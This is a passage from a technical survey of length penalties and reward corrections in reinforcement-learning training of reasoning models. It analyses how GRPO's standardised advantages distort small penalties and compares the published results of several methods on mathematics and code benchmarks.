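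The theorem also requires the dataset to differ from what the starting policy writes. If developers sample the dataset from that policy and know $\beta$, they can estimate the result of training without running it. They weight each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescale the weights to sum to one for each prompt, and compare the weighted averages under the original and corrected rewards. The estimate becomes unreliable when training would concentrate on answers that the starting policy rarely writes, which is also when reward exploitation is most likely to appear.

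Tests that use only rankings, such as agreement with annotators, don't measure the scale of the rewards, which affects training. Halving every reward leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the trained policy as doubling the drift penalty. Length corrections usually change the spread of the rewards, so some of their apparent effect may come from weaker or stronger training overall. GRPO mostly avoids this problem because it divides by the group's standard deviation.

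### What a convincing test would measure

By the companion theorem, developers can classify the result of a correction by comparing just two policies, one trained on the original reward and one trained on the corrected reward. They compare the policies' true quality and their averages for every misleading feature that the correction did not target. If none of those features changes, the correction succeeded if quality rose and was an overcorrection if quality fell. A change in any of them indicates a side effect or a substitution, depending on whether quality rose.

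This result follows almost directly, because the outcomes are defined by those same quantities. It is hard to apply because true quality is seldom available for open-ended answers, so developers need a measure that does not share the reward model's biases. They also have to decide in advance which features to track. Even if those features show no problem, the policy may have changed in some way that nobody measured.

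*Reward Bias Substitution* recommends tracking at least length, confidence and agreement with the user, and repeating the test with at least two different starting policies. Best-of-N selection can replace full training when compute is limited. If quality falls, developers can try subtracting only part of the estimated effect of length. If quality improves at some intermediate strength, the full correction was too strong. If no strength helps, the correction has probably removed information the reward needed.

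The paper applied this standard to 30 published works on correcting preference-based rewards, and none reported enough to meet it. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from the re-test described above. Another twelve measured an improvement in an optimised policy's answers but did not report the untargeted features. The remaining thirteen did not measure the effect on the policy's quality. None of the 30 measured confidence in an optimised policy's answers. This missing evidence does not show that most corrections fail, and the twelve with measured improvements may well be successes.

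So far, the direct evidence for substitution comes from only one policy of 3 billion parameters, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The tests also compare averages, which can hide changes that cancel out. For example, a policy that became more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones could be much less reliable but have the same average confidence.

The experiment also used the crudest correction, a fixed penalty per token, which was not fitted to the reward model's modest length bias (a within-prompt correlation of 0.134 on AlpacaEval). Subtracting a fitted curve or removing a direction might do less damage, because neither has to push answers below their original length. The next test should train the same policy with each correction, tuned so that answers end at the same average length, and compare factual accuracy and confidence. A drop in accuracy under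 the fixed penalty alone would point to that kind of penalty as the cause, while a drop under all three would make the shortening itself the likelier cause.

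## Length penalties for tasks with checkable answers

When a program checks the answers, the reward contains no preference for length that developers would need to remove. They add a length penalty simply to get the same results with fewer tokens. The simplest version subtracts a fixed amount per token from the correctness score $c$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$R=c-\lambda L.$$

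With $\lambda$ = 0.0001 per token, a right answer scores 0.9 at 1,000 tokens and 0.5 at 5,000, both well above any wrong answer. But GRPO learns from standardised advantages, and standardising can make even a penalty this small count as much as correctness.

### How standardising inflates a small penalty

Suppose a model gives four answers to a hard problem and all of them are wrong.

| Tokens | Reward, $\lambda=0.0001$ | Reward, $\lambda=0.000001$ | Advantage in both cases |
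|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −0.02 | −0.0002 | +1.34 |
| 400 | −0.04 | −0.0004 | +0.45 |
| 600 | −0.06 | −0.0006 | −0.45 |
| 800 | −0.08 | −0.0008 | −1.34 |

When all four answers are wrong, their rewards differ only through the length penalty, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels $\lambda$. Without a penalty, all four advantages would be zero. With even a tiny penalty, the shortest wrong answer gets a larger advantage than a right answer gets in a group where half the answers are right, so the model learns to give short wrong answers.

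The covariance of length and advantage in this group is −224, which is minus the standard deviation of the lengths. In a second group, the lengths have the same spread, half the answers are right, and right and wrong answers are equally long. Correctness accounts for most of the standard deviation of the rewards in that group, so a penalty of 0.0001 per token gives a covariance of only −10. The penalty therefore favors shorter answers about 22 times as strongly on the problem that the model cannot solve. Groups with no right answers are common on hard problems. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, 44% of groups of 16 contain no right answer.

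In the idealised model behind the covariance rule, the penalty hardly ever lowers the success rate on the problem itself. By the same rule, a small step changes the success rate $p$ in proportion to

$$\mathrm{Cov}(c,R)=p(1-p)\big(1-\lambda(\bar L_{\text{right}}-\bar L_{\text{wrong}})\big).$$

At $\lambda=0.0001$ this is negative only if right answers are more than 10,000 tokens longer than wrong ones. Any damage probably comes from other problems, where only length distinguishes the model's answers. The model learns to stop early on those, and the habit carries over to problems it could have worked out.

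In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics using GRPO and a length penalty that reached 0.3 points at the 8,192-token cap. After 400 steps, its average answer on MATH-500 had shortened from 5,553 to 3,279 tokens, and accuracy had fallen from 88.8% to 86.8%. By step 1,200, answers averaged 561 tokens and accuracy was 68.0%. On the harder AIME 2025 problems, accuracy had fallen from 30% to zero.

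### Penalising only right answers

If every wrong answer scores zero, an all-wrong group contains no differences to inflate. Arora and Zanette proposed a penalty of this kind in 2025:

$$R=c\left(1-\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{L-\mu}{s}\right)\right).$$

Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of correct answers to the same prompt, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With $\alpha=0.2$, a correct answer of average length scores 0.9, and one that is two standard deviations longer scores 0.82.

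The same distortion also occurs when every answer is right. With a fixed penalty per token, four right answers of 200, 400, 600 and 800 tokens get the same standardised advantages as the four wrong answers did, whatever the size of the penalty. Arora and Zanette's method avoids this because it compares each reward with the average of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation. DLER's batch-wise normalisation helps for a similar reason.

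Li, Lou and colleagues tested the same penalty on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, but with GRPO's usual advantages.

| | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME24 accuracy | AIME24 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 87.2% | 5,788 | 41.0% | 12,885 |
| $\alpha=0.01$ | 76.0% | 1,349 | 41.4% | 9,544 |
| $\alpha=0.2$ | 60.5% | 1,265 | 41.3% | 10,412 |

Making the penalty 20 times as strong shortened the MATH-500 answers by only another 6%. We would expect this if the penalty's strength mostly cancels on easy problems, where groups are often entirely right. Li, Lou and colleagues instead attribute it to the division by $s$. When right answers to an easy problem have nearly equal lengths, $s$ is tiny, so the formula penalises a few extra tokens as heavily as it would thousands on a hard problem. Both effects may contribute. The test is somewhat unfair to the original method, which does not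 standardise rewards.

Lee and colleagues tried a fixed bonus for short correct answers, $0.3\,(1-L/8192)$, in two runs with different random seeds. One run ended with 84.4% accuracy on MATH-500 and 2,255 tokens per answer, while the other collapsed to 59.6% and 591 tokens. They then added a length term for wrong answers in three more runs. All three collapsed, even the one where the term was a thirtieth as strong as the bonus. They conclude that length signals on wrong answers are the main cause of collapse.

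The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. The formula Lee and colleagues print for wrong answers, $-\beta(1-L/8192)$, gives longer failures a higher reward. Unless this is a misprint, the runs collapsed despite an incentive to make wrong answers longer. When the lengths in a group become nearly equal, the problem is that advantages do not shrink with the differences in length. Lee and colleagues argue that advantages grow without limit in this case, but their own formula gives an advantage of size 1 for any two unequal rewards, and no advantage in a group of 16 can exceed 3.87.

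GRPO-LEAD, which also collapsed in their tests, gives every wrong answer the same score. The collapsed runs whose formulas they list all gave shorter correct answers a higher reward, so groups in which every answer was correct may have caused much of the collapse.

Their own method, ACOER, also rewards only right answers for brevity, but adjusts the bonus during training. Leaving out the reward for format, a right answer scores

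$$1+\alpha_t\,g(L/B_t),\qquad g(x)=\frac{\ln\big(1+5(1-x)\big)}{\ln 6},$$

and a wrong one scores zero. The budget $B_t$ is 85% of a running average of the length of right answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens. The strength $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.02 and grows by 2% at a time, but shrinks by 5% when recent accuracy has dropped by two points or more. For answers more than 2% longer than the running average, $g$ is undefined, so the code must handle them separately.

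ACOER shortened MATH-500 answers by 62%, to 2,134 tokens, with accuracy almost unchanged at 88.4%. Plain GRPO also shortened them, to 4,091 tokens, so ACOER's answers were 48% shorter than those from ordinary training. On three harder benchmarks, ACOER's answers were 33% to 56% shorter than the starting model's. Accuracy on the hardest MATH-500 problems fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

These figures come from a single run of one small model, and one of the two runs with the fixed bonus also survived. In groups where every answer is right, $\alpha_t$ cancels just as $\lambda$ does, so lowering it does not reduce the pressure there. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) uses a similar method that adjusts the penalty as accuracy changes. It more than halved response length on mathematics at comparable accuracy and avoided the collapse that occurred with a fixed penalty.

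### Right answers with negative advantages

A length penalty applied only to right answers can also give a right answer a negative advantage. Suppose a group contains six right answers of 1,000 tokens, one right answer of 5,000 tokens and one wrong answer. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the short right answers score 0.9 each, the long one scores 0.5 and the wrong one scores zero. The mean is about 0.74 and the standard deviation about 0.31, so the long right answer gets a normalized advantage of −0.77, compared with +0.53 for each short one and −2.39 for the wrong one.

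Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DRPO*, regard such reversals as the root cause of the accuracy that length penalties cost. Their method compares the lengths of right answers only with one another. It builds on DisCO, a method that raises the average log-probability per token of right answers and lowers that of wrong ones. DRPO gives each right answer the weight

$$\omega=\frac{e^{(1-L/C)/T}}{\text{mean of the same quantity over the right answers}},$$

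where $C$ is the length cap and a smaller $T$ favours short answers more strongly. With $C=8{,}000$ and $T=0.2$, the short right answers in the example have a weight of 1.15 and the long one 0.09. The long answer counts for very little, but its weight is still positive. Wrong answers get no length term.

Li, Chen and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and averaged the results over four sets of mathematics problems. Responses averaged 3,053 tokens with DisCO and 1,502 with DRPO. Accuracy was about 73.3% with DisCO and 71.4% with DRPO, a relative loss of 2.6%. Arora and Zanette's penalty shortened responses less, from 2,975 to 1,841 tokens, with a larger relative accuracy loss of 7.1%. Responses shortened most on easy problems. On GSM8K, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses fell from 1,563 tokens to 356, with a relative accuracy loss of 1.1%.

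*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) also criticises combining length and correctness in one reward, partly because the penalty then doesn't match the problem's difficulty. Its method compares the lengths of correct answers with one another and scales the result by the group's success rate, so the pressure to shorten answers is weaker on hard problems.

However, a negative advantage for one right answer doesn't necessarily make the model less accurate. In the example, the advantages of the seven right answers add up to +2.39, so right answers as a whole still gain probability. Nor does a positive weight guarantee that an answer gains probability, because probabilities must sum to one. If a group has only right answers, any preference for short ones takes probability from long ones, whatever the signs of the weights. Reversals are harmful if the long answer contains a skill that the model needs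 on other problems.

### Multiplying instead of subtracting

Li, Lou and colleagues multiply the reward by a factor that falls with length. They call their method group relative reward rescaling, or GR³:

$$R'=R\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha L/\bar L},$$

where $\bar L$ is the mean length of the group. With $\alpha=0.33$, their setting for mathematics and code, a right answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. A wrong answer has no reward to lose. With right-or-wrong rewards, GR³ is therefore a right-only penalty, as Li, Lou and colleagues themselves show.

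The choice between subtracting a length penalty from the task reward and multiplying the reward by it matters when answers can earn partial credit. With subtraction, a policy can make up for a worse answer by writing a shorter one. With multiplication, shortening an answer that scores zero gains nothing. When Li, Lou and colleagues tried subtraction at several strengths, length fell quickly and the task reward dropped at every strength. A penalty from the reasoning model Kimi k1.5, which also lowers the scores of long wrong answers, made training collapse.

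Multiplication does not prevent reversals. If the wrong answer in the earlier example has 1,000 tokens, GR³ gives the long right answer an advantage of −0.71, hardly better than before. Standardised advantages average zero, so when nearly all answers are right, some right answers must have negative advantages, however small $\alpha$ is. Li, Lou and colleagues therefore aim only to keep the advantage non-negative for a right answer of average length, and they choose the largest $\alpha$ that almost always does so. They also discard groups in which every answer earns the full reward, because even this weaker condition fails there. This also removes the cases in which the penalty's strength cancels out, which may be an important reason why GR³ is stable.

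The table compares GR³ with GRPO on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B.

| Benchmark | GRPO accuracy | GRPO tokens | GR³ accuracy | GR³ tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 57.1% | 11,079 | 60.1% | 7,923 |
| AIME25 | 44.7% | 12,540 | 46.9% | 8,582 |
| AMC23 | 90.3% | 7,256 | 93.0% | 3,090 |
| MATH-500 | 92.1% | 5,006 | 94.0% | 1,764 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 42.4% | 10,956 | 41.6% | 7,504 |

GR³ was more accurate than GRPO on all four mathematics benchmarks and slightly less accurate on code. Li, Lou and colleagues suggest that shorter answers concentrate the learning signal on the steps that matter. Another possible reason is that more answers finished within the training cap of 16,384 tokens. The original model already averaged 13,213 tokens on AIME24, so many of its answers to hard problems would have been cut off. DLER, which relies on truncation alone, gave much shorter answers on AIME24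 (3,272 tokens) but solved only 49.5% of the problems.

### Letting length change only the strength of the signal

Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, rule out reversals altogether. Their method, QGLAS, computes the advantage $A_i$ from quality alone and only then adds a bonus for brevity:

$$\tilde A_i=A_i+\lambda_g h_i.$$

The factor $h_i$ lies between 0 and 1. It is above zero only if the answer has a positive advantage and is shorter than the average for such answers. Every advantage keeps its sign because the method only increases positive advantages. The group's strength $\lambda_g$ is larger when the favoured answers have similar quality scores.

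Weng and colleagues designed QGLAS for open-ended tasks with graded scores. They used it to train Qwen3-4B and GLM-4.7-Flash, a model with 30 billion parameters. Both models' answers were 32% shorter than with training on quality alone. The average benchmark score was 32.3 with QGLAS and 32.0 without it for Qwen, and 60.0 with it and 60.3 without it for GLM. At about the same length as QGLAS, GR³ scored 29.2 for Qwen and 55.1 for GLM.

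They also measured how often reversals happen on stored answers. With graded scores, GR³ reversed the sign of 11.73% of advantages. When they converted the same scores to two values, as if a checker had marked each answer right or wrong, it reversed only 0.30%. This casts some doubt on reversals as the root cause of lost accuracy on checkable tasks. However, most of the conversions marked a fixed share of answers as right, from a quarter to three quarters, so they are weak evidence about groups like the one with seven right answers out of eight.

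In the graded setting, reversals did reduce quality. When Weng and colleagues retrained with GR³ and set each reversed advantage to zero, the policy kept 86.8% of the quality gain from training without a length term, up from 75.5%, and its responses were nearly the same length.

QGLAS would need changes before it could shorten answers to easy problems with checkable answers. Its $\lambda_g$ is proportional to the gap between the highest and 25th-percentile rewards in the group. With right-or-wrong rewards, that gap is zero once more than about three quarters of the answers are right, so the bonus disappears on the problems where shortening is usually safest.

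### Waiting until the model is accurate

A length penalty at the start of training can discourage a model from trying longer solutions before it has learned which ones work. *Shorten After You're Right* (Yuan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a "lazy" penalty that applies only when the answer is right, training accuracy is improving steadily, and the answer is longer than the shortest right answer by more than a set tolerance. An earlier version, Short-RL, also switched the penalty off when accuracy in a batch dropped, according to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025).

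The tolerance also limits the distortion from standardising. If the shortest correct answer has 800 tokens and the tolerance is 200, every correct answer of up to 1,000 tokens earns the same reward. Once all the answers in a group are correct and within this range, their advantages are zero and the pressure to shorten stops. However, a single answer just outside the range would still get a large negative advantage.

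On logic problems, the method shortened responses by 40% while performance rose by 14 points. On mathematics, it shortened them by 33% and preserved performance. These lengths are averaged over training steps, so they don't directly measure how long the finished model's answers are.

### Longer failures and shorter successes

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping*, want a model to explore at length when it fails and to be concise once it succeeds. Their method, T2T ("thickening to thinning"), uses the reward

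$$R=\begin{cases}1-\alpha\,s\,p & \text{if right}\\ \alpha\,s\,(1-p) & \text{if wrong,}\end{cases}$$

where $p$ is the group's success rate and $s$ rises with length from 0 to 1. Keeping $\alpha$ below 0.5 ensures that any right answer scores above any wrong one. The penalty on right answers is strongest on easy problems, and the bonus for long wrong answers is strongest on hard ones.

On a problem that the model never solves, the longest wrong answer gets the highest reward. Lin and colleagues give a formula for the advantage that only subtracts the group mean, so this effect is proportional to $\alpha$. If the code also divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO normally does, $\alpha$ cancels and the model learns to write long wrong answers however small $\alpha$ is. Yeo and colleagues saw repetition under a similar incentive, so the same could happen here, although $s$ stops rising at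 a set maximum length.

Compared with GRPO, T2T raised the accuracy of Qwen3-14B from 29.1% to 39.6% on AIME24, and from 83.3% to 85.1% on MATH-500. The gains were smaller for most other models, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B dropped from 68.9% to 66.9% on MATH-500. Answers were shorter with T2T in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and 26% shorter for Qwen3-14B on AIME24. But Lin and colleagues compared lengths only on problems both methods solved. T2T encourages longer answers on unsolved problems, so the reduction across all problems may be smaller or zero.

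To separate the effects of the two parts of the reward, they trained Qwen2.5-3B with each one alone. On MATH-500, the model scored 47.4% with GRPO, 48.3% with only the penalty on right answers, 49.1% with only the bonus for long wrong answers, and 49.8% with the full method. This order fits their explanation, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

### A penalty that balances a reward for detail

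A simple penalty on every answer can work when another part of the reward favours length. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to answer questions about sound recordings. Its reward adds a rubric score $R_{\text{rubric}}$ for the reasoning and a term for brevity to the usual reward for a right answer in the required format:

$$R=R_{\text{outcome}}+\gamma R_{\text{rubric}}+\delta\Big(1-\frac{L}{L_0}\Big).$$

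Under plain GRPO, the reasoning shrank almost to nothing. With the rubric but without the penalty, length grew uncontrollably, since longer reasoning can satisfy more criteria. With both, length stabilized. An extra 100 tokens of reasoning increase the total reward only if they raise the rubric score by more than $100\,\delta/(\gamma L_0)$.

The rubric probably also protects against the distortion in all-wrong groups. The method discards any criterion that all or none of the answers in a group meet. The remaining criteria usually give the answers different rewards even when all of them are wrong, so the penalty isn't the only source of differences. The experiment doesn't show that the same penalty would be safe with only a right-or-wrong reward.

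### Comparing the methods on the same models

The published results are hard to rank because each method has a different baseline. The table lists the main result for each method. For Arora and Zanette's penalty, it uses the result that Li, Chen and colleagues measured.

| Method | Model and task | Compared with | Change in length | Change in accuracy or score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette | R1-Distill 7B, mathematics | Same method, no penalty | −38% | 7.1% relative loss |
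| ACOER | Qwen3-1.7B, MATH-500 | Starting model | −62% | 88.8% → 88.4% |
| DRPO | R1-Distill 7B, mathematics | DisCO | −51% | 73.3% → 71.4% |
| GR³ | R1-Distill 7B, AIME24 | GRPO | −28% | 57.1% → 60.1% |
| Lazy penalty | Mathematics | Training without it | −33% | About the same |
| QGLAS | Qwen3-4B, open-ended tasks | Training on quality alone | −32% | 32.0 → 32.3 |
| T2T | Qwen3-14B, AIME24 | GRPO | −26%, problems both solved | 29.1% → 39.6% |

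The evidence for ACOER and T2T comes only from mathematics, and ACOER's comes from a single model with 1.7 billion parameters. GR³ has the broadest support, with tests on mathematics, code and chat, but its tests on checkable tasks used models of at most 7 billion parameters.

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota made a fairer comparison in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on mathematics with Arora and Zanette's penalty, DRPO and a third method, ALP, each at several strengths, and also with no penalty. ALP's reward is

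$$R=c-\beta L\max(p,1/G),$$

where $p$ is the success rate on the prompt and $G$ the group size. It penalises length less on hard problems. But all answers in a group share the same factor, so standardising cancels it when every answer is wrong, unless training discards such groups.

With all three penalties, accuracy rose with average length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. No method was clearly best, so the length at which answers settled seems to have mattered more than the form of the penalty. These results are less favourable to DRPO than those in its own paper. DRPO was also unstable on another model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose answers to the same prompt varied widely in length. The researchers attribute the instability to DisCO's averaging within each response, which GRPO also uses.

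They also tried a method that samples 16 answers and trains only on the shortest eight, but answers grew longer. They suggest that leaving out long answers also removed the long failures, from which the model would otherwise have learned to avoid rambling.

A length penalty that is too strong lowers accuracy in a different way from one that is too weak. Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers per problem and recorded how often the most common answer was right. When responses were very short, the model often failed to settle on any answer, and its most common answer was wrong more often. When responses were very long, the most common answer was right on more problems, but individual attempts differed from it more often.

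For example, a model with medium-length answers might solve each of six problems out of ten on 70% of attempts and never solve the other four. Its accuracy is 42%, and a majority vote over many attempts gets 60% of the problems right. With longer answers, it might solve each of seven problems on 55% of attempts. Accuracy falls to 38.5%, but the majority vote rises to 70%. A developer who plans to combine many attempts may therefore want a weaker length penalty than one who will use a single answer.

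Accuracy still fell at very long response lengths when the researchers raised the test limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, so truncation was not the cause. The same pattern appeared on programming problems. With Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, ALP reached 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while training without a penalty reached 19.5% with more than 12,000. On Qwen3-1.7B, however, the model trained without a penalty was as accurate as the best ALP-trained model, or slightly more so.

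The best length also depends on how hard the problems are. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics benchmarks, accuracy kept rising with length for two of the three models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. A developer who tuned the penalty on MATH-500 could therefore make answers too short for harder problems without noticing.
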